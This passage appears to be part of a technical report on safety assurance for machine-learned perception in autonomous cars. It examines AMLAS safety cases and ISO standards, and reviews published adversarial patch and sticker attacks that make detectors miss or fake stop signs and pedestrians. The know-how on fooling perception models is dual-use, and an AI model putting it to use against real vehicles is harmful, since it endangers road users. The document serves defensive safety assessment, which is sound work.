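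The exclusion is hard to justify from AMLAS. ISO 21448 leaves attacks out of its scope, but that doesn't exclude them from a safety case built with AMLAS. The team also doesn't apply Note 7, the AMLAS test for including a security requirement. The team's hazard analysis lists missed pedestrians whatever the cause, so a jacket that hides its wearer from the model would contribute to a hazard the team already considers potentially fatal.

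Under AMLAS, developers should also document adversarial inputs in the erroneous behaviour log. SMIRK's log covers partly visible pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's poor performance at close range, but has no entry for attacks. The SMIRK team used version 1.1 of AMLAS, whose wording may differ slightly from that of version 1.

In the team's defence, SMIRK is a research demonstrator that nobody will attack on a road, and the paper states the exclusion openly. The exclusion also reflected a common view. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a review the team cites, treats adversarial attacks more as a security limitation than a safety concern.

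Some of the same researchers had earlier assigned attacks to the security process. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) worked through a checklist from a European Commission expert group as if they were a supplier selling SMIRK to a carmaker. They concluded that SMIRK would need certification under ISO/SAE 21434, with the carmaker leading the security effort. Certification would include audits for data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model). They called the checklist's more detailed questions about attacks "somewhat redundant" because certification already covered the subject. But neither of the two audits they name would cover a crafted jacket, because it reaches the model through the camera.

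SMIRK is only one case, and other teams may treat attacks differently. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS has been applied in the car industry, healthcare and aerospace. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones.

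### Whether the anomaly detector could stop a crafted input

An attacker could make SMIRK miss a real pedestrian with a jacket pattern that pushes the model's confidence below 0.448. SMIRK then finds no pedestrian and never runs the anomaly detector, so the detector cannot help. The detector may even give the attacker a second way to succeed, because it may reject the image if the pattern looks strange but does not fool the model. SMIRK does not brake in that case either, and one rejected frame is enough if it comes before braking starts. The radar still registers an object in the road, but SMIRK never brakes on radar evidence alone.

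A different response to rejected inputs would reduce the problem. In the design that Borg and colleagues assessed in 2021, SMIRK asked the driver to take over when it rejected an input, which would at least warn the driver. In the published safety case, SMIRK instead refrains from emergency braking and leaves the driver in control.

The anomaly detector is more promising against an attacker who wants to cause ghost braking, for instance with an object painted so that the model classifies it as a person. It rejected every plain shape in the tests, but those shapes were not designed to get past it. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a crafted pattern might change each pixel by at most 0.06, the example bound used by Hawkins and colleagues. If the autoencoder rebuilt the original image perfectly and ignored the pattern, the error would be at most 0.06² = 0.0036, just under the detector's limit of 0.004.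 A bolder pattern that changed a tenth of the pixels by 0.8 would produce an error of 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, sixteen times the limit.

On this rough calculation, the detector might catch a painted object and miss faint noise. But real autoencoders don't rebuild images perfectly, and an attacker could search for a bold pattern that SMIRK's autoencoder rebuilds well. An object that the model misclassifies as a person only within 10 metres would escape the check.

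Some evidence suggests that a similar detector can work. The survey *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (2021) describes an experiment on an emergency braking system whose neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle. The researchers used a variational autoencoder, a related type of network, to detect adversarial examples, and it did so effectively after a short delay. This makes the claim plausible for ghost braking, but SMIRK's detector would need its own test. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that attackers respond to each defence with stronger attacks, so the test would have to include an attacker who knows how the detector works. The software library that the SMIRK team used also offers methods designed for adversarial inputs, but the team chose one designed for outliers.

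### What an attack test would add

SMIRK's results support a claim about its average performance for a few simulated figures on an empty road in good weather. They also support the claim that SMIRK does not brake for four plain shapes. The random changes of up to 10% apply to speeds and distances, so they provide little evidence of what a person could do with a deliberately chosen pattern.

Even the results for "occluded" pedestrians, of whom SMIRK missed 226 in 1,031 images, are of little use for judging how it would handle an adversarial patch on someone's chest. The team counts a pedestrian as occluded when the box around the figure touches the edge of the image, so these results concern people who are partly out of view.

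An attack test would probably find failures in SMIRK. In *Adversarial Attack On Yolov5 For Traffic And Road Sign Detection*, Jain (2023) tried seven kinds of attack on the family of detectors that SMIRK uses and found it susceptible, with more errors as the changes to the input grew larger. Those attacks targeted road signs, so they don't show that SMIRK would miss a pedestrian.

The team's criticisms of AMLAS are mild. It found the method compatible with ISO 21448 but too general to settle the details of a particular project. Its main difficulty with robustness came from the simulator, which includes only the objects someone has added. The synthetic data therefore contained very few objects other than pedestrians, and the team considers it an open question how to specify such examples. The team relied on testing because it judged formal verification too immature for a model as complex as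 YOLOv5, so the safety case contains no proof of the model's worst-case behaviour, even under faint noise.

An attack test could reuse much of SMIRK's set-up. The team would first set limits on the attacker, for example a printed patch of a certain size on a pedestrian's clothing. It would then search for the patch that most harms the whole chain, including the anomaly detector, and report the worst collision as well as the average. The team chose its published test cases using systematic grids, but it suggests automated search to find weaknesses. It also recommends comparing simulations with controlled real-world tests, which would be essential for a crafted patch because one that works on a simulated jacket may fail when printed and worn in front of a real camera.

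## The 2025 AMLAS stop-sign example tested against an altered sign

The 2025 journal version of AMLAS, by Paterson and colleagues in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, applies the method to a component that detects stop signs, a common target in research on adversarial attacks. A detector could miss every altered sign and still meet the paper's requirements if such signs were rare in the test data. A team could prevent this without departing from AMLAS, but it would have to read the requirements strictly and add test cases that the paper doesn't mention.

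Paterson and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method and report no test results for a trained detector.

### From missed signs to missed frames

The component receives frames from a video camera. It draws boxes around objects in each frame, then classifies the contents of each box. The results update a database of nearby objects, which a separate decision component uses to control the car.

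The safety requirements start from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which the team might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The team divides this by the number of stop signs the car is expected to pass in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the team also works out how many of those frames the detector must find it in. The detection distance depends on the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road.

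This produces three requirements on the component (SR1 to SR3), which the team translates into two requirements on the machine-learned model (MLR1 and MLR2).

| Requirement | Content | How an attacker could break it |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Hide a real sign from the model |
| SR2 | Keep the probability of reporting a stop sign that isn't there below 1% in each frame | Put up an object that the model takes for a stop sign |
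| SR3 | Detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | Distort the box around a real sign |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs | Any of the above, in enough test images |
| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 across set ranges of weather, light, obscuration and damage | The same, within those ranges |

SR2 is less strict than it appears. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1% would produce a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision component has to wait for several detections before it brakes. Waiting filters out scattered errors but not a poster that fools the model in every frame. The car may then stop for no reason and be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues mention advertising boards as objects that a model might mistake for a stop sign, though they don't discuss boards designed to cause that mistake.

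### How many misses SR1 allows

SR1 gives no speed or frame rate, so both have to be assumed. For a car that approaches at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) with a camera that records 30 frames a second:

$$\frac{80\ \text{m}}{13.9\ \text{m/s}}\approx 5.8\ \text{s}\approx 173\ \text{frames},\qquad 0.05\times 173\approx 8.6$$

The detector may therefore miss the sign in eight of the 173 frames, and a ninth miss breaks SR1 for that sign. Nine frames last 0.3 seconds, in which the car travels about four metres. On this reading, a sticker that hides the sign for only four metres of the approach breaks the requirement, although the car would almost certainly still stop.

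The words "any stop sign" support this reading, in which SR1 applies to each sign separately. But a team could also reasonably pool the frames from all signs and check that the detector succeeds in 95% of them. Suppose a detector finds ordinary signs in 98% of frames and its misses are independent. It would miss nine or more frames for about one sign in 120 by chance alone. A team that applied SR1 to every sign would have to reject this detector, even though its scattered misses do no harm.

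Pooling, however, hides altered signs. Let *s* be the share of signs that someone has altered, and suppose that the same detector never finds an altered sign. If every sign contributes the same number of frames, the detector passes as long as

$$0.98\,(1-s)\ge 0.95,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le 1-\frac{0.95}{0.98}\approx 0.031$$

It can therefore miss three stop signs in every hundred completely and still meet the pooled requirement.

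The limit is higher still if the frames come from the car's own driving. The car slows down when it detects a sign, so it records more frames of that sign than of one it misses and drives past at full speed. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it records about 242 frames of a sign it detects and 173 of one it misses. The test data therefore underweights missed signs, and the detector passes until about 4.2% of signs are altered.

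These percentages are far above what the original safety target allows. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign in 100,000 miles and meets 50 signs every 1,000 miles. It meets 5,000 signs over that distance, so the target allows it to miss 0.02% of them completely. If 3% of the signs were altered and the detector missed all of those, the car would miss 150 signs over the same distance.

The gap arises in the step from detecting a sign to detecting it in each frame. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of 20 misses in a row would be about one in 10<sup>26</sup>, and almost any sensible decision component would find every sign. But a single alteration to a sign can cause a miss in every frame. A 95% detection rate per frame is therefore good evidence about missed signs only if the team also shows how the misses cluster.

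A team could report the share of signs for which the detector misses more than eight frames, separately for ordinary and altered signs. The result for altered signs would then no longer depend on how many of them the team included. With pooling, raising the share of altered signs from 3% to 10% would lower the detector's score in this example to 88%, and it would fail.

### What a mean average precision of 0.90 guarantees

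MLR1 combines the three component requirements in one figure. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. When the detector accepts less confident detections, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

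$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

where *p(r)* is the precision at recall *r*, and counts as zero for any recall that the detector never reaches. Mean average precision is normally the mean over several classes. For stop signs alone, it is simply the average precision for that class.

Suppose a tenth of the signs in the test images are altered, and the detector misses them at every confidence setting but makes no other errors. Its recall can't exceed 0.9, but its average precision is 0.90, so it meets MLR1. However, it fails SR1 even when frames are pooled, because it finds the sign in only 90% of them. A minimum average precision of 0.90 therefore doesn't guarantee SR1.

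Paterson and colleagues guard against this by requiring the team to show that its chosen limit satisfies all three component requirements. A careful team would notice the problem and raise the limit. But Paterson and colleagues appear to describe the check for SR3 backwards. They have the team show that boxes too inaccurate for MLR1 also violate SR3. To rely on MLR1, the team needs to show that any box that violates SR3 also counts as an error under MLR1. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to define precise metrics for such requirements remains an open question.

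### The 1,728 operating conditions

MLR2 extends MLR1 to six features of the operating environment. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare has four settings (none, or an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees), and ambient light can be normal, bright or dark. Obscuration of the sign is none, 10% or 50%, and damage is none, minor or severe. Altogether there are

$$4\times4\times4\times3\times3\times3=1{,}728$$

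combinations. A further requirement on the data, DR5, is that the team obtain samples of each viable combination, which presumably lets it drop some that can't occur. When the example data set has too few images of heavy rain, the team fills the gap with synthetic ones.

A third of the combinations, 576, include 10% obscuration. A splash of mud that covers a tenth of the sign and a crafted sticker of the same size fall under the same combination if the weather, light and damage match. The team might instead record the sticker as minor damage, but it would then be grouped with dents and scratches. Finer levels would not solve this, since the eight levels of occlusion in the 2021 road-sign example also don't distinguish mud from a sticker of the same size.

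One such cell contains a lot of variety. If the sign's face is divided into 100 equal squares, there are about 17 trillion ways to cover ten of them, not counting the choice of colour. Most are probably harmless, but an attacker looks for a harmful one.

Suppose the team fills a cell with 300 randomly chosen photographs of muddy signs and the detector finds every sign. The team can then be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 1% of signs with that kind of mud. This is useful evidence about mud, but it says almost nothing about the worst arrangement in the cell. MLR1 is also much more lenient than this test. Even if 30 of the 300 signs carried crafted stickers and the detector missed all 30, the cell could still just reach 0.90.

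Average precision can only be calculated for a set of images, so what MLR2 requires depends on which images the team chooses. This is true even if a strict reader might take "over the features and ranges" to cover every sign with 10% of its face hidden, whoever hid it. If the team filled the cell entirely with images of stickers it had found by searching for failures, MLR2 would come close to a worst-case requirement, whereas with mud and leaves it would be a requirement about average performance. A team could report that it had met MLR2 in either case.

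The six features also describe the sign and the conditions around it, but not other objects. The grid therefore leaves out a poster designed to make the model detect a stop sign, although such a poster would be a direct way to break SR2.

### Where a team could add altered signs

A team that wanted to include attacks could cite several passages in the paper. Paterson and colleagues keep the 2021 definition of robustness and add that the team must consider how "any, even small, changes" in the inputs may affect the model. They choose the features for MLR2 from conditions "known to compromise" the detector, and the team must justify why its list is sufficient. Stickers on signs are a well-known way to compromise detectors, so a reviewer could fairly ask why the list omits them.

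However, domain experts set the ranges to cover situations that are likely in operation, so a team could reasonably conclude that a crafted sticker is too unlikely to include. The paper also recommends combining AMLAS with standards for the wider system. Its example from the car industry is ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats.

The team in the example could also address altered signs when it chooses a model. It uses YOLO, the family of detectors that the SMIRK team also chose, and may start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. It records the known issues and benefits of this choice in the model development log. YOLO is known to be susceptible to attack, and its widespread use adds to the risk because an attacker can practise on a public copy. But when the team later chooses among the trained models, it compares only their rates of missed and false signs. It could also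 compare how often they miss altered signs.

For verification, Paterson and colleagues want data gathered with an "adversarial mindset", meaning that testers should look for difficult but realistic cases "within the intent of the system". The verification data doesn't have to be balanced, and the example adds images at the extremes of each range. It also adds combinations that are hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. A sticker that no driver would notice isn't hard for humans, but testers could include it because it may well have defeated an earlier system.

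### What the fog test proves

The most rigorous evidence in the example concerns fog. The goal is to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. The team uses DeepCert, a tool that provides both test results and formal proofs about how a neural network responds to changes in the environment. DeepCert combines a mathematical model of the fog with the neural network, and a single number, ε, sets the maximum fog strength.

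A simple model of fog blends each pixel $x_i$ with a uniform grey $g$:

$$x'_i=(1-t)\,x_i+t\,g,\qquad 0\le t<\varepsilon$$

The image is clear at *t* = 0 and would be solid grey at *t* = 1. DeepCert can prove that no fog strength below ε causes a misclassification of any image in the verification set. The proof includes strengths between the levels that a tester would try.

In the illustration, mean average precision declines as fog thickens and drops below 0.90 once fog strength exceeds 0.5. Paterson and colleagues say the team may argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement if 0.5 is more fog than the car should encounter in normal operation.

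This is a clear improvement on the pixel bound of 0.06, which Hawkins and colleagues criticised in 2021 as uninformative about rain. With fog of strength 0.5 and a grey of 0.8, a dark pixel of value 0.1 becomes 0.45. That change of 0.35 is almost six times the old bound, and a safety engineer can check it against real weather.

The proof rules out any misclassification of the images it covers, whereas the curve shows an average, so a detector could score 0.90 at strength 0.5 and still never find some signs in such fog. The proof applies only to the photographs in the verification set and to fog that behaves as the mathematical model assumes. In the simple model above, fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. AMLAS therefore requires an argument that the model represents the environment well enough.

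A proof about fog doesn't apply to stickers, because this kind of fog varies in only one number and a sticker varies in many. If a sign fills 100 by 100 pixels, a sticker on a tenth of it covers 1,000 pixels with three colour values each, so an attacker can choose 3,000 numbers as well as the sticker's position. The criterion of normal operation doesn't help either, since an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

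Some narrower proofs might be feasible. For a plain grey sticker in a fixed position, one number could represent the shade, and a proof would cover every shade from black to white. The team would have to repeat the proof for each position on each photograph, and it wouldn't cover printed patterns. Paterson and colleagues say that formal methods don't yet scale to the size of many industrial networks, as the SMIRK team also found. A proof about classes doesn't cover the accuracy of the bounding boxes, for which they suggest a separate method for small changes to the input.

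In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely. This can reduce performance, so the team repeats its verification on the final hardware. It would also have to repeat any attack search there, because a sticker that fails against the original weights might work against the rounded ones.

### The new deployment log

The 2025 paper changes Stage 6, where the 2021 guidance dealt with attackers. It replaces the erroneous behaviour log with a deployment assumptions log and omits the clause on adversarial behaviours. The label G6.6, which in 2021 marked the claim that the system tolerates predicted errors, now marks the claim that the integration tests have been passed.

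The new log covers hardware, sensors and software libraries. It also records assumptions about the inputs the model will receive in operation, and how the system will detect that it has left its safe scope. A new claim, G6.4, requires the developer to show that any violation of these assumptions during operation is acceptably managed.

A team could record the assumption that nobody has altered the stop signs on the route. This would be more transparent than leaving the attacker out, since G6.4 would then require a plan for when the assumption fails. But nothing in the paper's Stage 6 prompts the team to do so. If the team records only assumptions about the distribution of inputs, an altered sign counts as distribution shift, and the monitor has to detect one unusual sign in the few seconds before the junction.

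Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance on the road with its requirements and can switch to another component or mode. For SR1, this requires an independent record of where the stop signs are, such as a map, because the detector can't count the signs it misses. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the wider environment that call the requirements into question. When AMLAS was applied to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, problems during deployment led the team to revisit its hazard analysis. If someone published an easy method for altering stop signs, a carmaker would have good reason to revisit its own hazard analysis.

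The paper also omits Note 7, the 2021 test for when to include security requirements. It still limits requirements to those that affect operational safety, but its example of another kind of requirement is energy use rather than security.

### Whether York has withdrawn the clause

These differences don't establish that the York group has changed its position on attacks. The journal version is much shorter than the guidance, presents the method from the beginning and gives no list of changes. The same six people wrote it and the 2021 text.

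The university also still publishes the guidance separately. In August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page still offered the methodology and carried no notice of withdrawal or replacement. The full document is available from the centre's *Download AMLAS* page. A month earlier, the university had issued a revised edition of its guidance for complete systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which still leaves machine-learned components to AMLAS. It cites the AMLAS guidance on the university's website, without a version number, rather than the journal paper.

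University of York guidance on verification also lists adversarial vulnerabilities among the issues a team may assess with suitable tests and properties. This is consistent with York still regarding attacks as relevant, but the guidance is undated, so it can't show what the group thought after 2025.

The journal paper therefore most likely omits the clause because it gives a shorter account. Version 1 of the guidance contains the clause, but the wording may differ in version 1.1, which the software described in the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) follows. The software lets users set the number of performance and robustness requirements but limits other changes to the argument, so a team would probably have to enter a requirement about altered signs under robustness.

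A carmaker that wants to base its treatment of attacks on the clause should cite the guidance and its version number. If its safety case cites only the journal paper, the carmaker can't rely on the clause and would have to justify any work on altered signs from the broader wording on robustness and verification.

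## Experiments comparing natural disturbances with physical attacks

In most experiments, perception models that cope better with fog, dirt and damage are not reliably better at resisting crafted inputs such as a well-placed sticker, and training a model to handle one can make it worse at handling the other. This is evidence against treating crafted inputs as just another kind of distribution shift. But tests on real cars and in driving simulators show that an attack can fool a model without changing what the car does.

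### Models tested under both conditions

The largest comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image. It tested them on images with artificial corruptions such as fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, and against digital attacks that use a model's internals to search for small pixel changes that cause errors. It then compared each model's score on its worst corruption with its score under attack.

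Among detectors, the study found no correlation between robustness to natural corruptions and robustness to physical attacks. Detectors with a higher mean average precision on clean images also did better on corrupted ones, but they were barely better against attacks. The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because the detectors failed almost completely on a few corruptions, including motion blur, and a real relationship is hard to see when nearly every score is very low. The study reports that its findings also hold for average scores, which partly answers this concern.

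For segmentation, the result depended on the type of limit placed on the attack. When the attack could change every pixel by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, almost all the models failed, so the test couldn't rank them. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change, models that handled corruptions better also tended to resist attack better, though the correlation was not strong. The main results come from general photo collections, not road scenes, and all the attacks were digital.

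A sticker also hides part of an object, so a physical attack might succeed merely through occlusion. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test that controls for this. The researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the pedestrian held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them completely when the sheet carried a crafted pattern. The test was small, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't hold light and position exactly constant. But the paper hid about as much of the person in both cases, so occlusion alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

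Some studies now group weather and attacks together. *RESBev* (2026) calls both "corruptions". Its training set includes fog and two attack methods, and its test set adds snow, darkness and a third attack. Averaging results across weather and attacks, like calculating one score for pooled frames, can hide failures under attack. Other studies, such as *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), test only fog, rain, snow and night, so they provide no evidence about attacks.

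### Whether training for one helps with the other

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a model to recognise traffic signs in snow and rain. One was adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Another used realistic snow and rain generated by a separate model. The weather-specific methods consistently did better than adversarial training. The most robust of them searched during training for the generated weather that most confused the model, so a worst-case search helped when it was applied to weather.

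MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) report contrary evidence in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested four standard image models on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, under three attacks that someone could carry out physically: projected light, shadows and printed patches. One defence they tried was adding blur and noise to the training images, the sort of remedy a team would choose if it regarded attacks as distribution shift. The table shows the percentage of signs classified correctly before and after this change.

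| Model | Clean signs | Light attack | Shadow attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 → 92.8 | 75.8 → 68.7 | 61.4 → 48.8 | 50.4 → 44.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 → 91.6 | 73.8 → 75.6 | 56.7 → 43.7 | 55.3 → 52.6 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 → 97.4 | 75.6 → 76.5 | 71.1 → 58.1 | 66.9 → 66.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 → 92.5 | 71.1 → 56.7 | 68.1 → 44.8 | 58.9 → 56.1 |

Accuracy under attack fell in ten of the twelve cases, partly because the training made the models worse in general. The average loss under patch attacks was about 3 points, no larger than the loss on clean signs, but under shadow attacks it was about 15 points, nearly four times the loss on clean signs. The researchers prepared all the attacks on two other models and reused them unchanged, so an attacker who targeted these four models directly would probably do more damage.

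Some results do support a link between the two kinds of robustness. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that adversarial training also reduced a driving model's errors under six natural corruptions, including snow and frost. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) found that models trained on both images and language resisted unfamiliar attacks much better than specialised driving networks, without any adversarial training. MohajerAnsari and colleagues built on this idea by using written descriptions of signs to guide training, and accuracy rose under every attack they tried. Broader training may therefore help with attacks even if added blur doesn't.

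The type of attack also matters. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. On one recorded drive, inserting a crafted patch cut the driving score of a model trained with varied images by 10.2%. This was the most resilient model in that test, but it remained highly vulnerable to digital attacks. A carmaker that tested only patches could easily overestimate the model's robustness.

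One defence against physical attacks requires the model to tolerate occlusion. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses PatchCleanser, which covers parts of an image with square masks before the model classifies it. When a mask covers the whole sticker, the attacker's pattern can't affect the result. The defence can guarantee the right answer for any pattern on a sticker of limited size if the model recognises the sign under every pair of masks. Ordinary models often fail when a mask hides the symbol in the middle of the sign. Training the paper's best model on masked signs raised the share of GTSRB signs with this guarantee from 4.8% to 60.0%.

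Each mask covers 8 or 9% of the image, close to the 10% obscuration level in the 2025 AMLAS example. But the guarantee depends on checking every pair of masks on each sign, and testing a sample of muddy signs can't replace that check.

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) further blurred the boundary between natural disturbances and attacks in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. They generated sign damage that looks like ordinary cracks, rust and peeling paint but is chosen to make classifiers misread the sign. An inspector could reasonably record such a sign as worn. Training on these images also improved recognition of signs with real damage, so a team could use an attack search to find weaknesses to natural damage even if it never expects an attacker.

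### Published attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercially available cars against published attacks. The cars came from a list of five models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and the researchers didn't reveal which car gave which result. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, so one does both.

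The team used stickers to try to keep cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. It reproduced three published attack methods and prepared each on two publicly available detectors, because outsiders can't inspect the cars' own models. With five combinations of car and sign, this gave 30 set-ups, and the team ran each three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 set-ups and worked every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% when researchers moved an attack from one model to another. Both successful set-ups involved stop signs and the one car that recognises both types of sign. This car had recognised the unaltered stop sign in all three runs, so its performance on ordinary signs did not show that it was vulnerable.

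The researchers suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $f_j$ be the chance that the attack works in stretch *j*. To hide a sign, the attack must work in every stretch, whereas a fake sign has to work in only one:

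$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the fake sign about 97%. The team applied a version of this calculation to the three hiding attacks, using the models the attacks were designed for. Their average success rates fell from 57% to 7%, 87% to 45% and 48% to 5%.

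These formulas treat the stretches as independent. If a sticker that works in one stretch also tends to work in the next, hiding attacks would succeed more often than the formulas predict, and fake signs would succeed less often.

Memory also doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The car without memory withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that missed altered stop signs has memory. In many cases, the attacks probably failed because they didn't work on the cars' own models.

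The test conditions may have favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had much more time than usual to detect the sign once and remember it. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, which doesn't establish that the car would have driven through a junction. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons with otherwise ordinary signs, so they don't show whether the cars that resisted attack can cope with rain or damaged signs.

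The study is good evidence that a published attack rarely works on a car it wasn't designed for, but it provides much less evidence about an attacker who can buy the car and practise on it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported crafted speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial car.

Two of the same researchers later helped test fake signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images designed so that people see logos or graffiti but models recognise traffic signs. The images worked in 97% of tests on two commercial cars. This fits the prediction that memory helps an attacker who fakes a sign. But the team also used a new attack method, so memory can't account for the whole difference between 6.67% and 97%.

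### When the rest of the car absorbs the error

A safety engineer could reply that a model's errors matter only if they change how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier simulation study, supports this. The researchers tested five combinations of stop-sign attack and detector, and the most effective made the detector miss the sign 71% of the time. But when they added tracking, planning and control, the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked poorly at the distances where the car had to start braking, so the tracker had already registered the sign. However, when the researchers designed an attack for the whole system, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

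Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined more closely which parts of a system absorb errors. They tested three complete driving programs from a public competition (TCP, NEAT and Rails) in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker could place a printed patch in the scene and knew each program's machine-learned model, but not its other parts. One set of patches was meant to stop the car and another to steer it out of its lane.

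The stopping attack worked on all three programs. With TCP, the car drove past both a patch of random noise and a crafted patch that was less carefully prepared, so an unfamiliar object in the scene was not enough to stop it.

The steering attack failed against both TCP and NEAT. The patches changed the direction each model chose, but not the steering command that reached the wheels. TCP has a rule that compares the model's path with the next GPS point on the route and follows the GPS point if they differ too much. With this rule switched off, the same attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT has a similar rule, but the attack failed even without it, probably because the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands smoothed out the error. The researchers calculated that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of locations in the simulated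 town.

This is strong evidence that a car isn't necessarily vulnerable just because its model is. Repeating the attack with the rule switched off showed that the rule had protected TCP, and a carmaker could use the same method to support a claim in a safety case. But the protection was limited, because although the GPS route provides independent information about where the road goes, nothing in these programs reliably overruled a false reason to brake.

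The experiment covered two locations in one simulated town, and the programs date from 2021 and 2022. As far as the researchers know, no real vehicle uses them. All three use cameras but not lidar, so the results don't show whether combining sensors would have prevented the false stops.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found that a false stop also depends on how long the error lasts. They tested a more recent CARLA program with pedestrians wearing a pattern that the model could mistake for a stop sign. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still. Two who walked alongside the car, each wearing half of the pattern, stopped it in up to half of the runs. The car had to be slow enough for them to keep up, which limits where such an attack could work. Still, a test with one stationary pedestrian would have suggested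 that the system was safe.

An attacker who can keep adjusting the attack may do better still. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead of the simulated car displayed changing patterns, which led the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

Tracking and sensor fusion can also pass errors on. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) points out that many trackers depend on the same detector that the attacker fools. Attacks can break a real object's track into pieces or create tracks of objects that don't exist. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn that sensor fusion can amplify errors. A carmaker that relies on tracking or sensor fusion for protection would therefore need to test its system against an attacker who knows how the whole system works.

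## How ISO/PAS 8800 treats robustness and attack

ISO/PAS 8800 has binding requirements broad enough to cover a stop sign altered with tape, but those a committee member has made public don't mention attackers. Four published applications of the document deal with rain, fog, sensor faults and misheard speech, and none includes an input crafted to fool the system. Researchers report that the document suggests "adversarial testing", but as a way to keep an AI system's behaviour in line with human values.

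### The AI safety life cycle

In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI system provides a function such as sign detection. Its AI components may be AI models, such as trained neural networks, or steps that process data before or after a model. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the whole AI system and to its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the other components. In a sign detector, ISO 26262 would cover the program that resizes the camera image, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network that detects signs in it.

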